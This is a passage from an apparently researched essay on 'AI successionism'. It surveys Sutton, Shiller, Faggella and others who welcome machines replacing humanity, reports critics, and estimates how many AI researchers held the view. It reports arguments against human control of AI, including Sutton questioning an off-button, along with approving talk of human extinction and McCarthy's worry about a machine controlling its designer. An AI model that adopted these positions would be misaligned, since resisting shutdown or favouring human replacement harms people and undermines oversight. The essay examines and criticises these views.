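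Then Sutton warned against the entitled idea that humans were here first and should always have things their way. He found it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go as one person wants. He was thinking of people who want to control AI. But a company that builds a superintelligence is deciding the future for everyone else, and it is hard to see why that is less aggressive than asking the company not to build it.

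Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, whom they try to teach honesty and a refusal to do harm without planning their careers. Sutton wondered whether any values are universal, but accepted that teaching general principles makes sense. He added that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people," which he called very important. This condition is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If no organisation speaks for humanity, none can agree to succession on its behalf, and people who refuse will have to live with it anyway. Applied strictly, the condition would rule out most ways succession could happen.

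His objection to control is partly political. In Singapore he said that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control", which he thinks damages cooperation and invites abuse by the authorities. He would prefer to change the environment in which AIs develop so that cooperating is sensible for them. In Shanghai that September he said that some people and organisations stoke the fear of AI because they benefit from it, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). His worry about authorities is reasonable, but an AI with more power than any government would also be a centralised authority, unless several such AIs balanced one another.

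Sutton gave his bluntest answers to an essayist whose piece was excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* in October 2025. He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Parents may not want one, but they spend years keeping children away from knives, and the police intervene when adults turn violent. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA." He is probably right about DNA, but preserving it is seldom why people don't want to be killed.

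Sutton predicts succession and endorses it, and "embrace and prepare" comes close to an aim. He is also trying to build the kind of machine he has in mind, and has co-founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. However, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the company's goal as building agents that keep learning from their own experience, which doesn't commit it to replacing humans.

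### Derek Shiller's argument for better lives

Sutton talked mostly about the universe and attitudes to change. The philosopher Derek Shiller argued from the welfare of those who will live in the future in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*. He assumed that people will be able to build minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumed that it will be fairly easy to leave out the miseries of ageing and vices such as cruelty.

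His argument starts from the widely accepted view that it is wrong to make our own lives a little better if doing so makes the lives of future generations much worse, for example by heating the climate for profit. Why this is wrong is a well-known puzzle, because large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children. The people who suffer in a hotter world may therefore owe their existence to the policy that heated it, and if their lives are still worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Shiller concluded that the wrong must lie in bringing about worse lives when we could have brought about better ones. In that case, we should also have a reason to bring about better lives when we would sacrifice comparatively little to do so.

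Shiller argued that artificial beings could have much better lives than ours and might need less land, food and energy. Once we can build them, he concluded, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and leave them the Earth's resources. He added in a footnote that eradicating all other animal life would be about as plausible, because wild animals suffer so much.

Under Shiller's proposal, nobody would have to die early. Each generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial children for company. Shiller ruled out forcing anyone to take part and conceded that people may have a right to have children. He called replacement "the good and decent thing" to do but didn't say whether it was a duty.

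He considered three objections. The first was that struggle and imperfection make life better. He replied that humans are unlikely to have the ideal amount by chance, and that designers could build in whatever amount turned out to be best, including gambling problems and romantic failure. The second was that it would be better to improve humans. He said that starting from scratch would probably be easier, and that improved humans would still need a lot of farmland. The third was that humans add to the diversity of the world. He thought artificial beings could vary much more than humans do, and that if diversity required keeping humans, a token number would be enough.

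Shiller admitted that readers who find his conclusion absurd could take that as a reason to reject one of his premises, and he thought it "very reasonable" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious. This doubt is a bigger problem for his argument than he allowed. Suppose artificial lives would be twice as good as ours, but there is only a 40 percent chance that the machines feel anything. Replacing us would then have an expected value of 0.8 human lives for each one given up, and if the machines felt nothing, nobody would be left to discover the mistake. Ray Kurzweil had already conceded that no device could determine whether a machine was conscious without relying on philosophical assumptions.

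Extinction might also be a serious loss to us, even if nobody died early. People raise families, plant oaks and write down dying languages partly for people who will come later. Shiller compared attachment to our species with bias in favour of our own race or sex, but someone can want grandchildren without thinking that other people's grandchildren matter less.

The right to have children also creates a practical difficulty. If people keep it, humanity will die out only if almost everyone chooses to stop having children, because the descendants of those who continue will populate the Earth. Engineering our extinction would therefore require either near-universal agreement or the coercion that Shiller ruled out.

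Lavazza and Vilaça later made a more modest proposal, which was to create digital successors as insurance in case a catastrophe wiped out humanity. Erler objected that it would be more helpful to prevent the catastrophe. In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answered that the two efforts seem compatible and that human life is "full of value". They wanted successors to come after humanity, not to displace it. Their proposal also addresses Moravec's worry about asteroids and deadly viruses, since something of humanity could survive without people having to make way for it first.

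### Worthy successors in New York

Moravec had called intelligent machines "a worthy successor" in 1993 without saying what would make one worthy. Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market-research company and hosts the podcast The Trajectory, has organised meetings around the phrase. He defines a worthy successor, in a passage quoted by Truthdig, as a mind beyond the human, so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer" that it, rather than people, run the government and decide where life goes next. Unlike most people who have welcomed machine succession, he plainly has it as an aim, and he says that creating a worthy successor should ultimately be the only moral aim of artificial general intelligence.

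Faggella held one meeting in San Francisco in June 2025 and another at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. Sigal Samuel attended the New York meeting for Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She reported that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that shape US policy on AI.

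Faggella told his audience that the capacity for experience may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and feel kinds of bliss we can't imagine. He didn't want to tie morality forever to "23 chromosomes" (human cells have 23 pairs). They applauded loudly.

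Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, disagreed. He said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing" and insisted that this was still an option. Faggella called him brave for coming and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

Successionists can reply to Carson in two ways. One reply, which Sutton makes, is that a tool much cleverer than its owner won't stay a tool. The other is that using a conscious being as a tool would be wrong, especially if it is morally better than we are. The moral reply works only if someone builds a conscious machine, and people who want tools could try to avoid that. Sutton's reply is harder to answer because it also applies to machines that feel nothing.

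Faggella has also written that "whatever carries the most sentience SHOULD be the one running the show." A being that can feel more may have a stronger claim to good treatment, but we don't assign political power by depth of feeling. His longer definition avoids this mistake by also requiring capability and moral value. But it depends on what "you" would gladly prefer without specifying whose preference counts, and Carson presumably wouldn't prefer any such machine.

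In *Should The Future Be Human?*, a January 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were conscious and were clearly many separate individuals. He also cared about whether they would have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He thought science would probably survive in any case, since even an AI whose only goal was making paperclips would study physics to make them better, but he was much less sure about music. Nobody knows how to test whether an AI is conscious, so someone who took these conditions seriously would have a reason to slow down AI development.

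After the talks, a couple of dozen people went to a hotel balcony for drinks. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how best to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and that only a select group of people would make it through. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would in a sense live on because AIs had learned from human writing, and that he was okay with that "on the cosmic level".

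The guests disagreed about the main question, whether people would be part of what comes next, and not all of them accepted the name "AI successionist". The term is fairly new, and Samuel uses it as a critic. Attending such a meeting doesn't make someone a successionist, as Carson showed. The AI company researcher was speaking for himself. Samuel notes that most AI companies try to align their systems with human values, which many successionists object to.

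She also traces the movement's growth to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, which the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022. He wants people to develop AI as fast as possible and has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate." Someone who is indifferent to what minds are made of accepts replacement but does not necessarily prefer it. Some of the evidence that powerful people agree is thin. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me." That is a boast about speed, and someone who expects humans to stay in charge could make it.

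### The critics

Samuel's main objection is that nothing is valuable from the point of view of the universe. Value is always value to someone, she argues, and "we're valuable to us." This is a good answer to people who claim to speak for the universe, but it doesn't show that our interests should prevail, because conscious successors would be valuable to themselves as well. We would still have to decide how much their interests count against ours, and Shiller's argument requires only that those interests count for something.

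Samuel also thinks it isn't enough to defend humans exactly as they are. Pope Leo wrote in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that people have a pressing duty "to remain profoundly human". Samuel replies that humans have never stayed the same, as farming changed even the shape of our jaws, and that humanists need to say which further changes they want. She is right that they haven't answered this, but people can refuse to be replaced before they have decided what they want to become.

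Truthdig's essay calls the belief itself an existential threat no less serious than thermonuclear war. That seems too strong, since a belief kills people only if someone can act on it. The essay more usefully separates the forecast that the future will be digital from the value judgement that it ought to be. It argues that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley accepts the forecast and that many there also accept the value judgement.

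Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should build superintelligence in the near future, partly shares the value judgement behind machine succession. In an interview that Truthdig quotes, he said that if sacrificing humanity were the only reliable way to get superintelligences who care about each other and have fun, he "would ultimately make that trade-off." He added that this isn't the choice we face. He gave up his early plan because he stopped believing that a superintelligence would automatically be good, but he never came to think that humanity must be preserved in all circumstances. His dispute with Faggella is therefore mostly about whether anyone knows how to build a worthy successor, and Faggella has the burden of proof.

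### What the new advocates inherited

Most of these arguments are familiar. Sutton's stages of the universe resemble Hillis's history of life, and Page's competition for resources resembles Moravec's. Moravec was also cheerful about the prospect by 1989. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an article from that year in which he said that he "cheerfully concludes" humanity is living through its last century, and that he has suggestions for speeding up its end. He may have been having fun with his reputation, but he was describing humanity's end as something to aim for.

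The new advocates speak to people who are already building very capable machines, and they face organised opposition. Moravec's readers in 1988 could enjoy his robots as speculation about their grandchildren's time. By the time Faggella spoke in New York, AI systems could hold conversations and write software, and some of his audience worked for the companies that made them. Carson's group, the Pope and several journalists have answered the successionists on moral grounds, whereas Bill Joy had mostly warned of danger.

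Moravec said that machines would inherit our culture, and the researcher on the balcony could take consolation in systems that had learned from a great deal of it. But Sutton considers those systems a dead end. He wants agents that learn from their own experience and take as little as possible from people. Such agents would inherit little of our culture, so they wouldn't offer the researcher the same consolation, and it would be strange to call them our offspring.

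Moravec asked people to love intelligent machines as they love their children, but some enthusiasts now see having children as a competing commitment. In a recent interview that Truthdig quotes, Jaron Lanier described a lunch in Palo Alto where some young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby". They thought that parents become committed to their human child, when it is more important to be committed to the AI of the future.

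## How many people in AI held the view

The anecdote about Jaron Lanier's lunch can't show whether the young scientists there were typical of their field or very unusual. A poll would help, and Donald Michie took one in 1972. Michie directed research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh and had been a wartime codebreaker with I. J. Good. He polled sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in the field or close to it. "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence" (Michie, 1973), published in *Nature*, reports the results.

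AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that respondents split fairly evenly between about twenty years, about fifty years, and longer when asked how soon computers would match an adult human. Most expected success to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would ultimately take over human affairs. Of those who answered, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

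Michie didn't explain in his article how he chose the sixty-seven or how many of them skipped the takeover question. AI Impacts wasn't sure that he had run the poll himself. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, traced the questionnaire through the archives and found that Michie had. Michie first used it in June 1972 at a small conference he organised at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como, and later sent it to the larger group. He mostly invited friends and colleagues to the conference, so the sixty-seven may not have been a random sample either.

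The poll measured what people expected, not what they wanted. Someone who answered "substantial" might have dreaded a takeover or looked forward to it. The word "risk" makes the answers even harder to interpret, because someone who would have welcomed a takeover could have answered "negligible", seeing nothing to fear.

The question about culture is a little more useful. Enhancing human culture requires humans, so most respondents apparently expected AI to be good for people, at least for a while. But Hans Moravec could have given the same answer, because he expected people to do well for a few generations before the robots took everything.

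At the conference itself, the members came closer to asking about approval, because they sorted their predictions into good and bad. Ten men attended as members, including John McCarthy and one banker. Powell quotes an unpublished outline by one of them, Cordell Green of Stanford. The risks included "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems", and the benefits included a richer mental life for ordinary citizens and computer aids for artists. The group also considered the possibility that people would merge with intelligent computers to form "mixed societies". They put this possibility in neither list and described it as "controversial as to whether good or bad".

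Powell thinks this shows how strongly the group prioritized unrestricted research. It may just mean that a handful of leading researchers already disagreed about a merger in 1972, with some liking the idea and others not. That isn't evidence that any of them hoped machines would replace humanity.

### Counting the endorsers

We can also count the people whose own words endorsed machine succession or made it an aim. For the early AI community, a generous count comes to ten:

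| Person | Date of statement | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | 1976–1999 | None |
| Marvin Minsky | 1994 | Much of the essay describes a merger |
| Hugo de Garis | 2001 | Slightly too late, and the prospect terrified him |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | A 17-year-old outsider who left the decision to the superintelligence |
| Danny Hillis | 1998 | Wasn't sure the successor would be a machine |
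| Doyne Farmer and Alletta Belin | 1990 | Approved only if people did it well |
| Robert Jastrow | 1981 | A physicist, and mainly interested in uploading |
| Warren McCulloch | By 1969 | A spoken remark, conditional on machines having more fun |
| Claude Shannon | 1984 | Half-joking |

On a strict count, only Moravec and Minsky qualify, plus de Garis if we allow an extra year. A looser count would add Arthur C. Clarke, who came close to endorsing succession, and perhaps Ray Kurzweil, who wanted humans to merge with machines. It would be hard to reach twenty without including people who only forecast succession or relying on quotations that nobody has traced to a source.

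The American Association for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 1979, had thousands of members by the mid-1980s. If the field had two thousand people, which is a cautious figure, ten people would be half of one percent of it. Ten would be 15 percent of Michie's sixty-seven, but that comparison makes little sense, because the ten include McCulloch, who died before 1972, and Yudkowsky, who was born after it.

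Half of one percent is closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how common the view was. Most AI researchers published nothing about the fate of humanity, and the count treats all of them as if they had rejected the view, though some surely agreed with Moravec. A real estimate would require a survey of researchers, and nobody seems to have done one.

### Why the same names keep coming up

Journalists' interviews probably overrepresent the view, because a researcher who thinks robots will inherit the Earth is more interesting to read about than one who thinks the question is premature. Grant Fjermedal's book about the laboratories, for example, began with Moravec's group. Stefan Helmreich's fieldwork at Santa Fe was less selective, but he studied only one institute, where people already thought of their programs as alive.

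Historians have had a similar problem. Powell observes that insiders such as Pamela McCorduck wrote the earliest histories of AI and tended to celebrate its heroes. Powell also notes that later accounts often set Joseph Weizenbaum against these heroes as a lone heretic. This leaves little room for people who fit neither role. McCarthy thought it was too soon to speculate, but he still went to the conference on Lake Como. One history incorrectly states that he refused to go for that reason.

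Recent writing on the view also relies on a few people. David A. Price wrote a 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal* about people he called "cheerful apocalyptics". Futurism quotes him as saying that he had been used to two camps in AI, the optimists who thought alignment would be easy and the doomers who wanted a pause. He added the cheerful apocalyptics as a third camp, but it may be very small. According to the excerpt on Slashdot, he first came across the view when someone retweeted Richard Sutton, who was also one of the people he interviewed.

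*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) states that ideas in favour of succession "have gradually gained momentum". As evidence, it cites Sigal Samuel's article for Vox and the writing of Daniel Faggella, who organised the meeting that Samuel attended. It also cites the Way of the Future, a 2015 attempt to found a religion that would worship an AI. But worshipping an AI isn't the same as wanting it to replace humanity, since most believers expect to go on existing alongside their god.

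Sutton, Faggella and Larry Page appear repeatedly in these pieces, which may give readers the impression that many people hold the view. The repetition isn't evidence that the view is common, although it could be.

There is also a bias toward undercounting, because people who hold the view have reasons to keep quiet. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary attacking successionism, describes how Michael Druggan, an xAI employee, posted successionist opinions on X. Soon afterward, he announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of posts about his "stance on AI philosophy".

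### Researchers who wanted something else

McCarthy accepted most of the forecast. In 1972 he thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way, and that a machine as clever as a person would become much cleverer with the next generation of computers. But he thought robots were unlikely to want freedom or power, because someone would have to go to the trouble of programming such motives into them. He thought it would be easier and better to have the machines tell us how to achieve our own goals. He later wrote that giving an intelligent machine a body and humanlike goals would not necessarily be a good thing.

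In the speech he planned for Lake Como, which Powell quotes, McCarthy said that "with AI we will understand the consequences of alternate policies much better". People would still make the decisions, with advice from machines. He therefore rejected machine succession as a goal, even though he was more confident about machine intelligence than many who hoped for succession.

McCarthy also saw how his plan could fail. He assumed that people would work out how intelligence functions and then program it, but someone might instead build a system that improved itself in ways nobody understood. If such a machine worked for a reward that its designer gave by pressing a button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. McCarthy thought the efforts of the time were too primitive for this to be dangerous.

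Others at the time also wanted machines to add to what people could do. In a review that Powell quotes, Michie called himself a believer in the "technological extension of human powers". Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie at Edinburgh, proposed that machine intelligence should be substantially different from human intelligence, to avoid the worst effects on society. If Gregory's advice had worked, people and machines would have been good at different things, and there would have been less reason for machines to replace people.

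Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but he still expected people to have jobs. He relied on the principle of comparative advantage, which implies that even if machines are better at everything, it can be profitable to employ people in the work where the machines' advantage is smallest. Moravec would have answered that the principle doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on.

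Allen Newell, Simon's long-time collaborator, described his hopes in an essay called "Fairytales". He imagined a world full of small intelligences that help people rather than replace them, such as bridges that look after the people crossing them and street lamps that care about whoever stands underneath.

In *Flesh and Machines* (2002), Rodney Brooks rejected the idea that robots would replace people. He predicted a merger instead, because he expected people to put so much robotic technology into their own bodies that pure robots would never get ahead of them. Terry Winograd had written one of the most admired language programs of the early 1970s, but in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that such programs don't understand anything and that designers should build tools that help people work with one another. Because Winograd rejected the whole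 project of building minds, he didn't need a separate argument against being replaced by them.

McCarthy and Brooks considered a machine takeover and preferred something else. Simon and Newell, in these writings, described futures with people in them and didn't discuss whether anyone better should come afterwards, so it would be wrong to list them as opponents of succession, or as supporters just because they expected powerful machines.

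The most common attitude was probably to ignore the question. After the conference on Lake Como, Michie proposed a two-year study of the social implications of machine intelligence, with the same group as advisers. Lord Balfour, the banker, told him that there "seemed rather little support" for the idea. Michie then tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to hold a second conference, but each time he failed to find the money and the participants.

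Powell argues that the researchers were disingenuous when they said it was too early to speculate, since they had just spent several days speculating. She thinks they were partly worried about their funding. A critical report on British AI research was on its way, and Michie knew that it would hurt him. If she is right, some researchers kept quiet because they thought it unwise to share their opinions. But many were probably just busy. Human extinction would not have seemed very urgent, since programs at Edinburgh were then at the stage of stacking rings on pegs.

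### Estimates and surveys from the 2020s

The most direct recent figures come from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley quoted in AI Frontiers. He estimates that about 5 percent of AI professionals think AI will be fitter to survive than humans and that humans should embrace this and go extinct. He estimates that another group, about 10 percent, are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be "morally superior to humans" and think the universe would be better if AI replaced humans entirely.

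If nobody belongs to both groups, the total is 15 percent of AI professionals. Critch knows many people in the field, and he at least separates two reasons for the same conclusion. But the commentary doesn't describe a sample or define "AI professional," and someone who often argues about extinction will meet more people with strong views on it than a random sample would include. The figure is an informed guess and could easily be several times too high.

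The commentary also argues that the second group is influential, citing leading figures at AI companies who have ties to effective altruism. It describes this movement as close to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing no matter whose it is. Utilitarians could conclude that happy machines should replace us. Yet the commentary concedes that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction, so we can't estimate the number of successionists by counting utilitarians. People often accept a theory without accepting everything that seems to follow from it, sometimes because they haven't noticed the implications.

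Surveys with proper samples mostly measure how likely people think extinction is. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports on a survey of the American public. In 2023, 47.9 percent agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. These add up to more than 100 percent, so if the same people answered both questions, at least one in twenty agreed with both, which suggests that some respondents hadn't thought carefully about what extinction involves.

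Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises a series of polls by AI Impacts that asked people in the field how likely AI was to cause human extinction. By September 2026 such estimates were reaching a much wider audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after the public discovered that leading researchers put the odds of extinction at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Many people wanted to know why anyone would build a technology they thought might destroy us.

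The odds that researchers give are forecasts, like the answers to Michie's poll, so they don't support the possible explanation that the builders don't mind the outcome. A researcher who says 20 percent may be working to bring the number down, or may believe that less careful people would build the same thing anyway. Another who says 1 percent may wish the number were higher.

Questions about worry aren't much better at identifying people who held the view. The 2023 survey also asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". A person who answers "not at all concerned" may think it won't happen, or may think it will and be content with that. Almost everyone who gives this answer presumably means the first, but successionists would give the same answer.

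Even the word "existential" can mislead. According to AI Frontiers, Nick Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", meaning threats to intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", meaning threats to humans. Thriving machines would count as intelligent life under the first definition, so someone using it could expect humans to die out and still report a low risk of existential catastrophe.

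To establish how many people in AI held the view, a survey would need a question on whether it would be good or bad for AIs to take humanity's place. The question would have to specify whether the machines are conscious and whether anyone dies early, because people would answer very differently about Derek Shiller's gradual replacement than about a massacre. The survey would also need a category for compromises. The same commentary describes a proposal by Carl Shulman and Bostrom in which machines with a huge capacity for wellbeing get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans keep the rest. People would disagree about whether that counts as survival or replacement.

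Without such a survey, we can look at what people argue about when they discuss AI in public. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to analyse interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The models identified each speaker's conclusions and the stated and unstated premises behind them, then sorted the premises into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. Two human coders checked the results for thirty of the speakers.

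The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, and the models classified 82 percent of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. The speakers disagreed mainly in their forecasts and their claims about causes. For example, Yann LeCun is optimistic about AI and Roman Yampolskiy is not, but both treat human extinction as unacceptable and disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

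If many of the guests had defended machine succession, more of the disagreement would probably have been about values, because someone who welcomes human extinction disagrees with most people about what is good. So the study is some evidence that few people defend succession openly, at least on one popular podcast. It is weaker evidence about what people believe. Speakers left 42.5 percent of their value judgements unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise, and the models filled them in. If a guest makes light of the danger, a model will probably add the premise that the guest wants humanity to survive. The labels have a similar weakness, since a guest who was cheerful about being replaced could easily have been labelled an optimist.

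## How sincerely the view was held

A man who tells an interviewer that robots should inherit the Earth may believe it, but he may also be teasing the interviewer or enjoying the attention. Nobody can look inside his head to find out, but we can ask four questions about what he said and did:

1. Did he say it in earnest, or as a joke or in fiction?
2. Did he repeat it over the years and to different audiences?
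3. Did saying it cost him anything?
4. Does his conduct fit it?

No single test shows whether someone sincerely held the view. Jokes can express real opinions, as Claude Shannon's remark about rooting for machines probably did. Repetition doesn't prove belief, since Samuel Butler kept up a joke about machines for nine years. People also often hold sincere opinions without giving anything up for them or acting on them. But someone who states the view seriously, repeats it, makes sacrifices for it and acts on it probably means it.

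It also matters which claim we are testing. Hans Moravec could have sincerely believed that robots would outcompete people and still have been putting a brave face on it. The table therefore applies the tests to the claim that machine succession would be good:

| Person | In earnest? | Repeated? | Costly? | Does his conduct fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hans Moravec | Yes | Yes, for more than twenty years | Very little | Yes, but it also fits a simple wish for useful robots |
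| Danny Hillis | Yes, as a hope | Yes, with more conditions later | Very little | Only if people are part of what comes next |
| Marvin Minsky | Yes | In talks and one long essay | Very little | It fits merger better than replacement |
| Rudy Rucker | Mostly fiction | Evolving robots often, replacement never clearly | Nothing | It gives no sign either way |
| Hugo de Garis | Yes, and so was his fear | Yes, in a 2001 draft and a 2005 book | Perhaps some | Yes, he designed artificial brains for a living |

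Moravec repeated his view more consistently than the other pioneers. He argued for it to readers of science fiction and popular science, to journalists, and at an Austrian arts festival. He revised his figures, including his calculations about the retina, and added a comfortable retirement for humans to his account of the future, but he kept the same conclusion. Reworking the calculations suggests that he wasn't only trying to shock people.

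Personal sacrifice is the least useful test of sincerity here, because hardly anyone gave up anything for the view. Moravec was a research professor, and two leading university presses published his books. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) describes a visit to Moravec's old institute at Carnegie Mellon, where many people said they had never discussed his claims before, although many of the older faculty had read *Mind Children*. His colleagues seem not to have punished him for his views or adopted them. Michael Druggan, who left xAI over his posts, apparently lost more than any of the five.

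De Garis is a partial exception. He said publicly that his own line of work might lead to billions of deaths, a claim unlikely to attract funding. People who exaggerate for gain usually leave out what would put others off, so his stated fear makes his enthusiasm more believable.

### Moravec's warehouse trucks

Moravec published his last book on the subject in 1999. On 20 February 2003 he and Scott Friedman founded Seegrid. In *To See the World*, Moravec (2004) said the company would commercialise thirty years of work on robot perception. Seegrid makes driverless trucks that move goods around factories and warehouses. A worker walks a truck along a route once, and the truck can then drive it alone.

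The trucks use a method that Moravec developed at Carnegie Mellon. The software divides the space around the vehicle into a three-dimensional grid, then combines many camera views to estimate which cells contain something solid. This was a big improvement on the robot he finished at Stanford in 1980, which took about ten minutes to travel a metre and got confused about every twenty metres.

Seegrid's warehouse trucks fit well with Moravec's plan for creating humanity's heirs. He thought intelligence would grow out of machines that had to get around in the physical world, and he expected the first generation of such machines to need about 1,000 MIPS. Seegrid's first products ran on about 2,000. In 2011, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Vision*, he said he wanted "fully intelligent robots that can do anything that a person can do" and called the trucks "just a stepping stone".

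Moravec also kept working on robotics. He was at Seegrid full-time when he spoke to New Venturist's *Automation Is Now* (2012), and Fortune (2015) reported that he was still its chief scientist. When Geraci wrote to him, he replied that he had no time to discuss the future because he was busy bringing it about. That could be a statement of purpose or a polite way to avoid an interview. Geraci adds in *Engineering Prophecies* that Seegrid went bankrupt, but the company survived and still advertises autonomous lift trucks.

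Moravec's conduct is good evidence that he wanted intelligent robots and thought he knew how to get them, but much weaker evidence that he wanted them to replace humanity. Someone who only wanted to spare workers heavy lifting could have founded the same company, and Moravec told New Venturist that the human body "was never meant to move pallets!" His customers bought the trucks to save time and money.

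Moravec's view may have grown out of his love of robots. Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans Moravec biography* says that he built his first robot at ten, from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He loved robots long before he had an argument that they should inherit the universe. If the love led to the argument, that wouldn't make him insincere, but it would give us a reason to check the argument carefully.

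### Hillis's clock

Hillis has spent more than thirty years on a mechanical clock meant to run for ten thousand years. He began thinking about it in the late 1980s or early 1990s, around the time he was running a company to build a thinking machine. In *The Millennium Clock*, Hillis (1995) proposed that it tick once a year and that a cuckoo come out every thousand years. In 1996 a group of his friends set up the Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking and is building the clock.

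In the 1995 essay, he treated the clock and the coming of intelligent machines as parts of the same subject. He wrote that graphs of population, carbon dioxide and computer memory all shot upwards just after the turn of the century, and he called that point the Singularity, "the end of everything we know". He then told a story about an Oxford college whose builders had planted oaks in 1386 to provide replacement roof beams centuries later. He wrote that he couldn't imagine the future, but that he cared about it and felt responsible for making sure "that the change comes out well."

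Most people who heard about the clock assumed Hillis was joking. Levy (1999) assured *Newsweek* readers in *Clock of Ages* that he was serious, and the work since then has removed any doubt. Axel and Hillis discussed that work in an interview for the art platform e-flux. By then, the builders had made roads to a mountain in Texas, tunnelled into it, and sent a robot with a diamond saw up a shaft to carve a spiral staircase. They had also installed about sixty tons of machinery, roughly half of the clock.

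Hillis designed the clock for visitors. It shows the date of the last visit until someone winds it, then catches up to the present. Visitors can take home a rubbing of the date. He told Ferriss, in *Legendary Inventor Danny Hillis (Plus Kevin Kelly)*, that people wouldn't care about a clock that ticked away in a mountain without caring whether they existed. He also said he believes people will be there when the ten thousand years are up and decide what to do with it.

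Danny Hillis's 10,000-year clock includes a staircase for human visitors, which he would have had little reason to build if he expected machines to replace humanity within a century or two. The clock is therefore evidence against the idea that he hoped for replacement. It is stronger evidence than an interview because the project took decades of work and substantial help from Jeff Bezos.

But it doesn't show that he expects people to stay as they are. In the same 2024 conversation with Ferriss, he called humans a transitional phase, "halfway between monkeys and what we're going to become", and said he was excited by what we would become. He thought nearly everyone would want a chip in their brain once the chips worked well. His "we" includes the successors, so the visitors he has in mind may be very different from people today.

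He also told Ferriss that AI is an existential risk "for humans as we know them", and that what is good about humans might go on in AIs. He was offering a consolation in case of disaster, which is far from hoping for one. He thought it more likely that AIs would help people with problems such as climate change and epidemics. He also didn't build the clock to argue for any of this, since he told Axel that it "doesn't really have an agenda."

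### Minsky and cryonics

Minsky served on the scientific advisory board of Alcor, an organisation in Arizona that stores the bodies or heads of dead people at very low temperatures in the hope that someone will be able to revive them. When he died in 2016, Alcor would not say whether it had preserved him. Geraci also notes that Minsky and Ray Kurzweil were among the directors of transhumanist groups, which want to use technology to overcome ageing and other human limits.

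These connections make it more believable that he meant what he wrote in his 1994 essay, where he wanted people to live for centuries by replacing their worn-out parts. But they required little of him. An eminent scientist can lend his name to a board without changing anything about his life, and can think cryonics deserves research without expecting it to work.

An interest in cryonics is hard to reconcile with indifference to human survival. A person who truly didn't mind whether any humans lived on would have to explain why he made an exception for himself. He could consistently want to stay and watch the successors arrive, but that makes him sound more like someone who hopes to join them. Cryonics fits very well with the hope of merging with machines, since the frozen patient would wake up, get better parts, and gradually become one of the new beings.

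Cryonics also depends on what the successors are like. A frozen person needs somebody in the future who is willing to revive him, and if machines have replaced humanity by then, the machines will have to do it. Moravec thought robots were likely to resurrect us, and someone who shared his confidence could plan to be frozen and still welcome replacement. But the plan would require successors who care about individual humans, and Moravec's arguments about competition don't guarantee that they would.

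For comparison, *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) describes believers who arranged their lives around the end of the world. The Panacea Society, a small religious group formed after the First World War, believed that the English market town of Bedford was the site of the Garden of Eden. Its members, mostly wealthy single women and widows, bought houses there to be near the garden and their prophet. They left so much money that a charity is still spending it. The last member, who died in 2012, was still waiting for Jesus to return.

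None of the five men did anything like this. But the Panaceans expected to see their prophecy come true, whereas Moravec expected human control to end only after 2100, so he could reasonably keep his job.

### Noble and the wish to leave the body

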